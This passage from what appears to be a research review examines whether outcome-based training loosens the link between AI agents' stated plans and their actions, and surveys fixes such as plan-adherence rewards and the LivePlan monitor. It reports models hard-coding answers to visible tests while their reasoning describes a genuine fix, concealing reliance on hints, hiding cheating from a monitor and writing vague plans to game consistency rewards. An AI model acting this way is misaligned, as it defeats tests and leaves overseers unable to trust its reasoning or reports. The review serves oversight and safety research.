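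Huang and colleagues also counted two kinds of mismatch in Video-R1-7B, another model trained with reinforcement learning. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. The toy case produces only the second kind, because there the mismatched action earns the reward. Most of Video-R1-7B's mismatches lost it a reward, so they need a different explanation, such as difficulty turning a conclusion into the right option.

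*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used a test closer to planning. The model watches a video of someone doing a task, often in a kitchen, and chooses what the person should do next. GRPO raised accuracy on familiar kinds of scenes from 38.4% to 52.3%, but the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9% of cases. In one example, the model suggests moving the ball to the golf tee in its reasoning, but its answer is to hit the ball with the club.

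The paper gives no figure for the model before GRPO, so the 57.9% doesn't show whether training changed consistency, though it is often read as evidence that GRPO damages it. The measure is also stricter than a check for contradictions, because the judge assessed whether the reasoning was sufficient to support the answer.

Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting version. Chen and colleagues argue that this penalty restrains the reasoning more than the answer because the reasoning is much longer. When they removed the penalty, consistency rose from 57.9% to 70.0%, and accuracy also rose. In another pair of runs, applying the penalty separately to the reasoning and the answer raised consistency from 61.7% to 76.8%.

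These results fit the toy case well. A penalty that slows changes to the reasoning more than changes to the answer would leave the model writing old reasoning before new answers. If this explanation is right, some of the damage comes from how developers set up the training, and they could avoid that part without rewarding consistency.

*OS-Oracle* (2025) found a similar inconsistency in a critic model, which judges the actions of agents that operate computers and phones. During GRPO training, the critic sometimes gave reasons why an action was right and then judged it wrong.

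### Shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

An agent can also learn a shortcut during training while its reasoning continues to describe the proper method. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, created two such opportunities and tracked several models through training. (This is a different team from the one that built the plan-adherence judge.)

In the first, Gemma 3 1B solved arithmetic problems that each came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor. The guesses were correct 75% of the time. Ordinary outcome training taught the model to copy the guess. Its accuracy leveled off near 75%, it followed wrong guesses more and more often, and its reasoning seldom mentioned the guess.

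They also tested how much the answer depended on the prompt and how much on the reasoning. They changed the guess in one place or the other and measured how far the probabilities of the answers moved, calling the two shifts K(prompt) and K(reasoning):

balance = (K(reasoning) − K(prompt)) / (K(reasoning) + K(prompt))

The balance ranges from −1, where only the prompt affects the answer, to 1, where only the reasoning does. Under ordinary outcome training, it became increasingly negative. The model was learning to answer directly from the prompt, as the toy model learns to take action a regardless of its plan.

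In the second case, which was more like an agent's work, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty code and was rewarded only for passing tests it could see. It learned to write lookup tables that listed the expected answer for each visible test, and soon passed nearly all of those tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its reasoning almost never mentioned the lookup tables and instead described an analysis of the bug. If that reasoning counts as a plan, the model learned silent substitution from an outcome reward.

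A lookup table was rewarded because the researchers deliberately designed a flawed reward. It would have received no reward if hidden tests had been included. Real rewards also have gaps, and they usually don't cover a step like the planned backup, since skipping it rarely changes the test results.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems with no shortcut, then tested it with wrong hints. With more training, the model became less likely to mention a hint when it followed one. This is perhaps the most worrying of the three results, because nothing in the training rewarded the model for hiding its use of hints.

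### Reasoning that stops responding to the situation

The link can also become useless even when plan and action match. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents built on LLaVA, a model that takes images as input, to play a card game. The agent sees four cards and builds a formula equal to 24, one number or symbol at a time. The reward depended only on the agent's actions.

During training, the agent's thoughts lost their variety and stopped fitting the cards. At two checkpoints, facing different cards, it wrote the same thought, "I should append '10' to the current formula", and then played 10. Wei and colleagues call this "thought collapse". Using a larger model didn't help, nor did doubling training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps.

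This agent scores perfectly by the definition used for plan fidelity, because it announced a 10 and played a 10, but both the thought and the action were wrong for the situation. The case shows that outcome rewards can fail to maintain useful reasoning when a task is too hard for the model and few attempts earn a reward to learn from. It doesn't show the link between plan and action weakening as reward rises, because success also stalled.

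Because the thoughts were much longer than the actions, the training method multiplied the thoughts' contribution by a separate factor to balance the two. Such a factor can make the model learn thoughts more slowly than actions. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the absence of any reward for thoughts, and they found that supplying corrected thoughts during training worked much better than outcome rewards alone. But they don't report how changing the factor affects the collapse.

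*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied a less visible version of the problem, in which an agent's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the task. With X for the input and Z for the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning divides into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures how much an agent's reasoning Z varies across attempts at the same task X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much one can learn about the task from the reasoning. Developers often monitor only the entropy, which can stay high while the mutual information falls to nearly zero. The agent then writes many different plans that barely depend on the task.

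To detect reasoning that has lost its connection to the input, the researchers take the reasoning from a batch of tasks and calculate which task makes each piece most likely. With 64 tasks, completely disconnected reasoning would be matched to the right task by chance 1.56% of the time. Across their training runs, a measure based on this method had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while measures of variety had slightly negative correlations.

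They trace the cause to the size of the training signals. For one task, with C a constant, the gradient from the reward satisfies

|g(task)| ≤ C √Var(R | X)

where Var(R | X) is how much the reward varies among attempts at that task. If the agent succeeds on all eight attempts, or fails on all eight, no attempt is better than the others and the reward teaches it nothing. The KL penalty and a bonus for variety still apply, however, and neither depends on the reward. When the researchers sorted tasks by reward variance, the reward's gradient grew with the variance while the gradient from the other two terms stayed flat. On low-variance tasks, those terms therefore dominated the update.

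Leaving low-variance tasks out of each update made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance, which supports this account. It is less clear why the KL penalty would contribute, since it keeps the model close to its starting version, whose reasoning presumably did depend on the task. The bonus for variety seems a more likely cause.

This research compares reasoning with inputs, not with actions. If plans become generic while actions still suit each task, mismatches between plans and actions will increase, unless the plans become so vague that any action fits them.

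### Training that leaves the link intact or strengthens it

Other experiments suggest that outcome rewards can bring actions closer to reasoning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a game in which each of several buttons gives a different average reward. A standard strategy, UCB, scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for rarely tried buttons. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

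The 27-billion-parameter model wrote out this strategy and computed the scores. It identified the right button in 87% of its rationales. Even when the rationale was correct, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. This knowing-doing gap existed before any of the outcome training in the experiment.

The researchers then trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models on the game's rewards. Both then earned rewards closer to those of perfect play, and the share of buttons the smaller one tried rose by 12 percentage points. Schmied and colleagues conclude that the training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The better play is consistent with that conclusion, but in their main analysis they measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which had not been trained on the game's rewards. The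 smaller models may have improved by reasoning better, by following their reasoning more closely, or both.

When the 2-billion-parameter model in the same paper was trained without writing any reasoning, it ended up only about as good as the untrained model that did write reasoning. Reasoning was therefore valuable in this game even after training. If the argument from the toy case holds, outcome rewards should preserve the link between plan and action under those conditions.

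Results on a wider range of tasks are mixed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports results for models trained on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems with automatically checkable answers. After training, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of the tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if the effect depends on the task and has no general direction.

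Some researchers had reported that reasoning becomes more informative early in outcome training, even though training doesn't reward this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this on several model families in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They found that the effect depends heavily on the training data, and that diverse data and instruction-following examples are critical. They attribute the gains mainly to the model's responses becoming less varied and to greater attention to the prompt, not to the answer depending more on the reasoning. An observer could then predict the model more easily even though its answers depended no more on its written reasoning than before.

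Developers also train models to reason in fewer words, which adds a second pressure to the reward for correct answers. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared 15 such settings, using three models and three training methods. They measured how much a model's reasoning on one question helps an observer predict its answer to a similar one:

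gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. But one method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily lower the gain. The change in gain correlated weakly with the change in reasoning length (0.46) and strongly with the change in how often the model gave the same answer when asked again (0.87).

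In one of the study's cases, training seems very likely to have weakened the link between the model's reasoning and its answers. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels and cited glucose in its reasoning as the deciding factor. Afterwards, it still cited glucose as the main risk for patients with slightly raised levels, but its answers for those patients were nearly random. The gain for this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model was trained on competition mathematics, so the damage appeared in an area where it had received no reward. Because the study compares each trained model with the original, it can't separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from that of rewarding short ones.

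The training had much less effect on whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a user's opinion or a misleading cue had influenced the answer, except when it severely shortened the reasoning. A model can apparently become worse at acting consistently on its reasons while still disclosing the unusual ones.

### Agents at successive checkpoints

The closest evidence on agents comes from *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tracks agents through training in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. At each checkpoint, the researchers had the agent choose its next action once after reasoning and once without it.

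Both choices improved at about the same pace, and they increasingly agreed. The agents were learning to pick the right action directly from the task description and history, which corresponds to β rising in the toy case. But reasoning kept roughly the same advantage throughout, so the pressure to keep it useful wouldn't vanish.

The researchers also replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning from another situation that led to a different action. Later checkpoints were more likely to ignore the replacement and take the action they would have chosen without reasoning. As with the inserted wrong arguments described earlier, this may be good judgment, because the replacement text didn't fit the situation.

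One possible explanation is the length of agents' prompts. While the model wrote an action, about 80% of its attention went to the prompt and 20% to the reasoning, so training on the action mostly strengthened the direct path from prompt to action. On mathematical and medical questions with short prompts, agreement between the two choices didn't rise much during training.

Most of these results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates successful examples, but the paper reports similar trends for reinforcement learning. This suggests that outcome rewards aren't the only kind of training that makes an agent's actions depend less on its written reasoning. Any training that teaches an agent to recognize the right action from its history could have the same effect.

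### From one answer to a whole plan

It is plausible but unproven that rewarding only outcomes makes agents follow their plans less closely. The derivation shows that such rewards don't favor agreement between plan and action for its own sake, and several experiments found that reasoning and answers became less consistent with each other. Other experiments found no decline. The two best-known figures for inconsistency, 57.9% in *GRPO-CARE* and 58% greedy choices in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, don't measure a change caused by training.

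Nearly all of these experiments compare reasoning with the answer or single action that immediately follows it. Most use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and several use models that process images, where perception errors can cause a mismatch. None compares a multi-step plan with an execution trace at different points in training.

Long plans could be more vulnerable. At later steps, the results of earlier actions often show what to do next as clearly as the plan does. The plan then makes little difference to the choice of action, so α − β is small from the beginning and an outcome reward has almost no effect on the plan. That would fit Oota and colleagues' finding that a plan in the context changed success only slightly.

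But a plan can also preserve information that the agent won't see again, such as a setting it read at the start. The plan then stays useful late in the task, and outcome rewards should strengthen the agent's reliance on it. Training could therefore make agents follow some steps of a plan more closely and others less. They would probably follow the backup step less, because it seldom affects the reward.

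### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would train one agent in a single run, rewarding only outcomes, and measure how closely it follows its plans as training proceeds. The tasks should be solvable in several ways, so that the agent can succeed without following its plan. Fixing software bugs would work, with a reward only for passing hidden tests. At the start of training and at ten or so regularly spaced later points, the agent would write a plan for each of a fixed set of new tasks and then attempt the task.

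The researchers would score each trace against both the original plan and the current plan. They would also count checkable and dropped steps, so that they don't mistake vaguer plans for plans the agent follows more closely. People should label a sample of traces from every checkpoint, because an automatic verifier may make more mistakes as the agent's style changes.

The researchers would need nearly 700 tasks per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of unfaithful runs from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint would reduce that number somewhat. They should also repeat the whole training process at least a few times, since the share could rise or fall by chance in any one repetition.

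An agent's actions could still match its plan out of habit. To check for this, the researchers could score each plan against a trace from a different run of the same task. If plans match the traces from their own runs no better than those from other runs, the plans probably aren't guiding the individual runs.

Researchers could have the agent's initial and final training checkpoints carry out each other's plans. If the final agent follows both its own plans and the initial agent's poorly, training has changed how it acts on plans. If it follows the initial agent's plans well but its own poorly, the problem lies in the plans it now writes. Adding an unusual but harmless step to some plans would show whether the agent still acts on the text.

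Two further training runs would test the explanation. The first would slow learning on the words of the plan but not on the actions, which should increase mismatches if the toy case is right. The second would show the agent some necessary information only while it was planning, so that the plan was the only way to carry that information forward. Outcome rewards should then maintain or improve fidelity to the plan on the steps that use the information.

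Successful runs would give the clearest evidence of whether outcome rewards loosen the link between plan and action. If they do so in the way the toy case describes, successful runs should depart from their plans more often as reward rises. If departures occur mainly in failed runs, the agent is more likely having trouble carrying out its plans, as the web agents did when they tried to open pages that didn't exist.

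## Methods that bring actions closer to the plan

Rewarding outcomes doesn't directly reward agents for following their plans, so several groups have tried to make agents follow them more closely by intervening during training, just before the model acts, or during a run. Simpler measures described earlier, such as repeating the plan every few steps or having software hand out its steps, raised success in some settings but didn't clearly make agents more faithful to their plans.

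### A reward for following the plan

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to both plan and act. The model writes a list of steps, takes one action, and then revises the steps that remain. Training has three stages, all using GRPO:

| Stage | Who writes the plan | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model | Correct format, following the plan, completing the task efficiently |
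| 2 | The model in training | Correct format, a good plan, completing the task efficiently |
| 3 | The model in training | Correct format, completing the task efficiently |

In stage 1, DeepSeek-V3 also scores each action against the current step of the plan. An action gets 2 if it fully complies, 1 if it partly complies and 0 if it doesn't comply. For example, if a step calls for several tools, an action that uses only one of them gets a 1.

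Llama 3.1 8B's adherence score rose sharply in stage 1, then stayed level or rose slightly in the later stages, when it no longer counted toward the reward. This suggests that a model can keep following plans under outcome rewards once it has learned to. But by then the model was writing the plans itself, so the score could also have not fallen because the plans became easier to follow.

Task performance also improved. The table shows average scores, which combine completion and efficiency, on six benchmarks of household tasks, word games, mazes and similar problems.

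| Model | Reinforcement learning without plans | PilotRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 69.8 |

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward for following plans. Dropping stage 1 lowered the average across the three models by 2.9 points, but also removed DeepSeek-V3's plans from training. Dropping stage 2, which has no separate adherence score, lowered the average by about as much. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the environment during training and judged the final results, so the scores may partly reflect that model's preferences.

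Planning reduced the trained agent's token use on long tasks to about 450 per task, from 560 with a ReAct loop, but increased it on short tasks from 180 to 300. Most of the extra computation is in training, where a large model has to write plans and score actions.

### Matching a robot's motion to its stated intent

Agreement between plan and action is easier to measure in robots because software can compare a stated movement with the actual one in centimeters and degrees. *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes CoRAct, a training method that bases a reward on this comparison. Before each sequence of eight small actions, the robot's model writes how the gripper should move and turn, whether it should open or close, and where it should end up in the camera image.

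The model produces actions by gradually refining random noise, so different starting noise leads to different actions. For each situation, CoRAct draws eight starting points, generates a sequence from each, and scores it:

R = −(λ₁e₁ + λ₂e₂ + λ₃e₃) + λ₄ exp(−d/τ)

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the errors in position, rotation and gripper state relative to the stated movement. The model also predicts an image of the result, and d is the distance in that image between the gripper and the stated endpoint. The λs are weights, and τ sets how quickly the last term shrinks as d grows. Training makes starting points with above-average scores more likely and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

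| Measure | Without the alignment rewards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 0.40 cm | 0.17 cm |
| Gripper state matches the text | 69.8% | 91.8% |
| Endpoint error in the predicted image | 6.0 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| Success on VLABench | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| Success on RoboCasa | 73.5% | 75.5% |

The robot followed the text it wrote much more closely but succeeded only slightly more often. Writing the text in the first place had a larger effect on success, raising it from 39.2% to 47.5% on VLABench.

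Closer agreement between a robot's stated movements and its actions may matter more when the statements can be corrected. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the stated movements. On a flower-insertion task, this raised success from 24% to 52% without the alignment rewards and from 26% to 66% with them. The pattern was similar but weaker on a second task. With about 50 trials per task, the larger gain with the rewards is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if a robot that follows its stated movements more closely makes better use of a good plan.

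CoRAct generates only one sequence at run time, so the extra computation is in training. The method also needs demonstrations from which software can determine the intended movement. It covers only the next few actions, and Zhang and colleagues leave subgoals and long plans to future work.

Some methods for "aligning" language with action don't reward agreement between them. *RoboAlign* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) has a model reason before it acts and rewards it when the action matches one from a human-guided demonstration. This improved success on a robotics benchmark by 17.5% over ordinary fine-tuning. But the reward never compares the action with the reasoning, so, like an outcome reward, it can reward an action that doesn't follow from the reasoning.

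### Training the text to predict the behavior

Instead of pushing actions toward the text, one can change the text so that it better predicts the actions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) do this in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. For a prompt x, the model writes n pieces of reasoning, z₁ to zₙ, and an output after each. The reward for the i-th piece is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

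where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the average piece of reasoning for the same prompt.

A model could increase this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless words signal a particular output. To discourage this, the method penalizes the model for changing how it turns a given piece of reasoning into an output. The reward updates only the reasoning, and the penalty updates only the output.

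In one experiment, the researchers started with a coding model they had trained to pass the visible tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor. It often described a general solution and then wrote a program that listed the expected answers. The new training raised the share of programs that agreed with the reasoning from 6.8% to 78.6%, and the share of correct programs from 11.2% to 48.6%.

Training improved the model mainly by changing the plans it wrote. The original model could already carry out honest plans but rarely wrote them. When the researchers gave it the trained model's reasoning, it wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, nearly as often as the trained model did with the same reasoning.

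A second test used harmful requests. The researchers cut the reasoning off at various points, identified the latest plan in it, and let the model answer. The table covers only cases where the model answered safely, so any plan to comply in them was one the model didn't carry out.

| Benchmark | Plan to comply, before training | Plan to comply, after training |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 68.8% | 23.6% |
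| StrongREJECT | 51.2% | 44.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.0% | 58.9% |

On HarmBench, plans to refuse or redirect the request rose from 16.2% to 38.8%, and the share of cases with neither kind of plan rose from 15.0% to 37.6%. About half of the large drop therefore came from text that no longer contained either kind of plan. This prevents many false alarms from a monitor, but it doesn't mean that the model carries out more of its plans.

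On HarmBench, cutting the reasoning short changed the chance of an unsafe answer less after training than before, which suggests that the reasoning didn't gain influence over these answers. But in the coding test, its measured influence rose sixfold.

The method needs no human labels, but it has to score every output in a group after every piece of reasoning in that group. Anwar and colleagues tested it on single responses and note that the scoring would take more and more computation for agents that take many steps.

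### Choosing among actions before running one

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, leave the model unchanged and filter its actions. Their robot writes a subgoal, such as picking up a can of soup. The software then samples ten action sequences and simulates each one until the robot would write its next subgoal. GPT-4o compares an image from the start of the task with the predicted final image and judges whether the sequence achieved the subgoal. The robot runs the first sequence that passes.

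Filtering catches cases in which the robot plans to pick up the soup but reaches for the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the robot's written plans were almost always right, so most failures came from carrying them out. Filtering raised success on these tasks by about 8%, to between 94% and 97%. On new combinations of familiar skills, it beat earlier methods by up to 15%. With an unfamiliar camera angle and background, success fell to 45%, still well above the alternatives.

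Wu and colleagues measured success rather than agreement with the plan. But the plans on familiar tasks were correct, so the higher success on those tasks probably reflects actions that fit the plan better.

Checking ten candidates took about a third of a second, mostly spent waiting for GPT-4o. A bigger obstacle is that a physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which would make mistakes. The predictions here were nearly perfect because the researchers ran copies of the same simulator that the robot was working in. The filter also can't help if none of the ten candidates works.

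A check on the final state can also miss a skipped step such as the backup, because a successful migration produces the same tables with or without it.

### Catching drift during a run

LivePlan, the monitor that Liu and colleagues built for SWE-agent, compares each proposed action with the run so far before the action takes effect. It uses fixed rules to detect ten kinds of drift. Three are the plan violations described earlier, and the others include looping, repeating an action, and spending too many steps in a row on one phase.

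If the agent violates the plan or repeats itself, LivePlan blocks the action and adds advice to the agent's context. It blocks at most five actions in a row so that the agent can't get stuck. For milder problems, it lets the action run and adds advice afterwards. The advice is either a stock message or, at most once every five steps, a suggestion from a stronger model that reads the bug report and the agent's recent steps. The stronger model recommends only the next step, not a new plan.

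The table shows the share of issues resolved on SWE-bench Pro, with two partial versions of the system for comparison.

| Setup | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| Rules with stock advice only | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Stronger model advises every five steps, no rules | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

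Agents also followed the plan more closely, mainly by covering more of the planned phases and doing them in the right order. The share of finished runs with a plan violation or a loop fell from 55.6% to 34.4% on SWE-bench Pro and from 40.3% to 13.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The added cost averaged about $0.08 per issue across both benchmarks.

Better fidelity probably explains only part of the extra success. Rules with stock advice, which mostly keep the agent on track, added 2 to 6 percentage points. The stronger model can also suggest where the bug is or how to fix it, which would help even an agent that followed its plan perfectly. Some of the gain is also due to chance. On issues that had the same outcome in two runs without the monitor, LivePlan added 3 to 10 points instead of 5 to 15.

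LivePlan rarely turned a success into a failure. When it did, the advice was usually right and the agent failed to carry it out. In one case, the stronger model identified all five parts of a fix. MiniMax-M2.5 made some of the changes, later undid one, and submitted an incomplete patch. Advice is a short plan, so an agent that doesn't follow plans reliably may not follow advice reliably either.

Following advice can also cause problems. The researchers compared LivePlan with SAGE, a system that reviews a completed attempt and writes a new plan for another try. In one run, SAGE's plan named a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it. The agent had solved the same issue without the plan.

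A blocking rule is an appealing option for a step that must never be skipped. Software could block a migration until a backup has succeeded, regardless of how the agent interpreted its plan. But like the scoring constraints described earlier, such a rule helps only if someone thinks of it beforehand.

### How a reward for agreement can backfire

The main objection to training for fidelity is that an agent can improve its score by changing its plans instead of its actions. Let F(p, a) be the score for how well actions a match plan p. The gradient has the same form as for an outcome reward:

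∇E[F] = E[F ∇log π(p) + F ∇log π(a | p)]

The first term makes the agent more likely to write plans that its actions already match. The second moves its actions toward the plan, which is the intended effect.

Scoring agents on how closely they follow their plans can lead them to write vague plans. If an agent is updating a database, a detailed plan gives it more steps to miss, whereas nearly every run would match "update the database safely". The agent can therefore raise its score by writing a vaguer plan, without changing its actions.

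An agent trained to match its actions to its plans can also learn to write plans that fit its habits. If it makes a backup in only 5% of runs, whatever it planned, its actions will match the plan much more often when the plan doesn't include a backup. Training would therefore teach it to leave the backup out of the plan.

For oversight, a vague plan is worse than one that fits the agent's habits, because it can hide an omission such as a missing backup. If the plan accurately describes what the agent will do, a developer who reads it can see that there is no backup and ask for one. The training in *Monitorability Is Trainable* is meant to change the text to fit the behavior, which helps predict what a model will do but doesn't teach it to follow a plan that someone else wrote.

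There is some evidence that models can game rewards for consistency. *CLARity* (2025) tested a reward that used pattern matching to check whether a model's reasoning agreed with its answer. The model learned to write short responses in a fixed format that fit the patterns, and its accuracy fell by 11.4%.

The reward that Anwar and colleagues used could also encourage a model to copy its answer into its reasoning. On a set of science questions, reasoning that contained only the final answer scored slightly higher than the model's real reasoning, 102.7 against 100.1. After training on the coding task, about 35% of the reasoning contained copied parts of the program. Removing the copies barely affected the monitor's ability to detect cheating, so copying doesn't explain the improvement on the coding task.

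PilotRL's second stage can be gamed this way because a plan's score depends partly on whether the agent's actions follow it. Plan scores dipped briefly at the start of the third stage, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the planner was adapting to what the agent could do. If so, the plans may have become more realistic or merely easier.

Agreement rewards don't have to reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues rewarded agreement between reasoning and answer only when the answer was also correct, and checked agreement by shuffling the answer options. Compared with ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on math questions, and consistency recovered. *CORA* (2026) also found that a consistency reward generally improved answers, especially on puzzles that depend on intermediate reasoning. Requiring a correct answer prevents a model from earning the reward by agreeing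 with bad reasoning, but it doesn't stop the reasoning from becoming vague.

### Ways to close the loopholes

One reply is to reward specific plans. For example, a developer could subtract the plan's average match with actions a′ from other runs:

F(p, a) − average of F(p, a′)

A plan vague enough to match every run would then score zero. *Monitorability Is Trainable* similarly gives no reward to reasoning that fits all of the sampled outputs equally well. This is the closest thing to a test of the idea, although it involved single responses rather than plans for a series of actions. The increase in missing plans on HarmBench suggests that such a reward doesn't guarantee explicit commitments.

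Comparing runs has another weakness. If the agent plans a backup and makes one in every run, the backup step matches all the runs equally well and earns no reward, so training would do nothing to keep it in the plan. Scoring a plan's level of detail directly would avoid this. Anwar and colleagues' judge does something similar by labeling a plan "undetermined" if it is too vague to compare with the output, but they used the judge to evaluate the model, not to train it.

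Developers can also fix the plan before they train the agent to follow it, which removes the first term of the gradient. CoRAct does this with movements taken from demonstrations, and PilotRL does it in stage 1 with plans from DeepSeek-V3. Lu and colleagues' usual procedure scored 69.6 on average, compared with 67.3 for a version that applied all the rewards at once while the model wrote its own plans. Fixing the plans first may therefore help, but task scores don't show whether the plans in the other version became vaguer. This method also can't keep plans from becoming vague once the model starts writing its own.

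A third possibility is to reward open revision, so that an agent doesn't have to choose between following a bad plan and losing reward. None of these studies tested such a reward. It would have to give credit only when the agent states the change before acting and has found a good reason for it. Otherwise, the agent could write "I will skip the backup" before every migration and still receive full reward. PilotRL has a similar problem, because the planner can revise the remaining steps after every action without penalty. A simple test would be to fill the disk in half of the training runs and see whether the agent learns to change its backup plan only in those runs.

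### Effects on fidelity and on success

| Method | Plan fidelity | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| PilotRL | Adherence score rose during training | 3 to 7 points higher than reinforcement learning without plans |
| CoRAct | Position error fell by more than half | 2 to 4 points higher |
| *Monitorability Is Trainable* | Agreement rose sharply in coding but not on every safety benchmark | Correct programs rose from 11% to 49%, starting from a model trained to cheat |
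| *Do What You Say* | Not measured separately, but probably better | Up to 15% better than earlier methods |
| LivePlan | Agents covered more phases, in better order | 5 to 15 points higher |

All five methods improved task success in at least some tests, and there is direct evidence that four made agents' behavior agree better with their text. But only LivePlan compared whole runs with a multi-step plan, and that plan was the standard bug-fixing procedure, not one the agent had written. The others measured agreement for single steps, short movements or single responses.

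It is also unclear whether better fidelity caused the higher success. CoRAct gives the cleanest comparison because its two versions differ only in the alignment rewards. Fidelity improved a lot between them, but success improved only a little. That makes sense if the robot's stated intent was often wrong, since carrying out a wrong intention more precisely doesn't complete the task.
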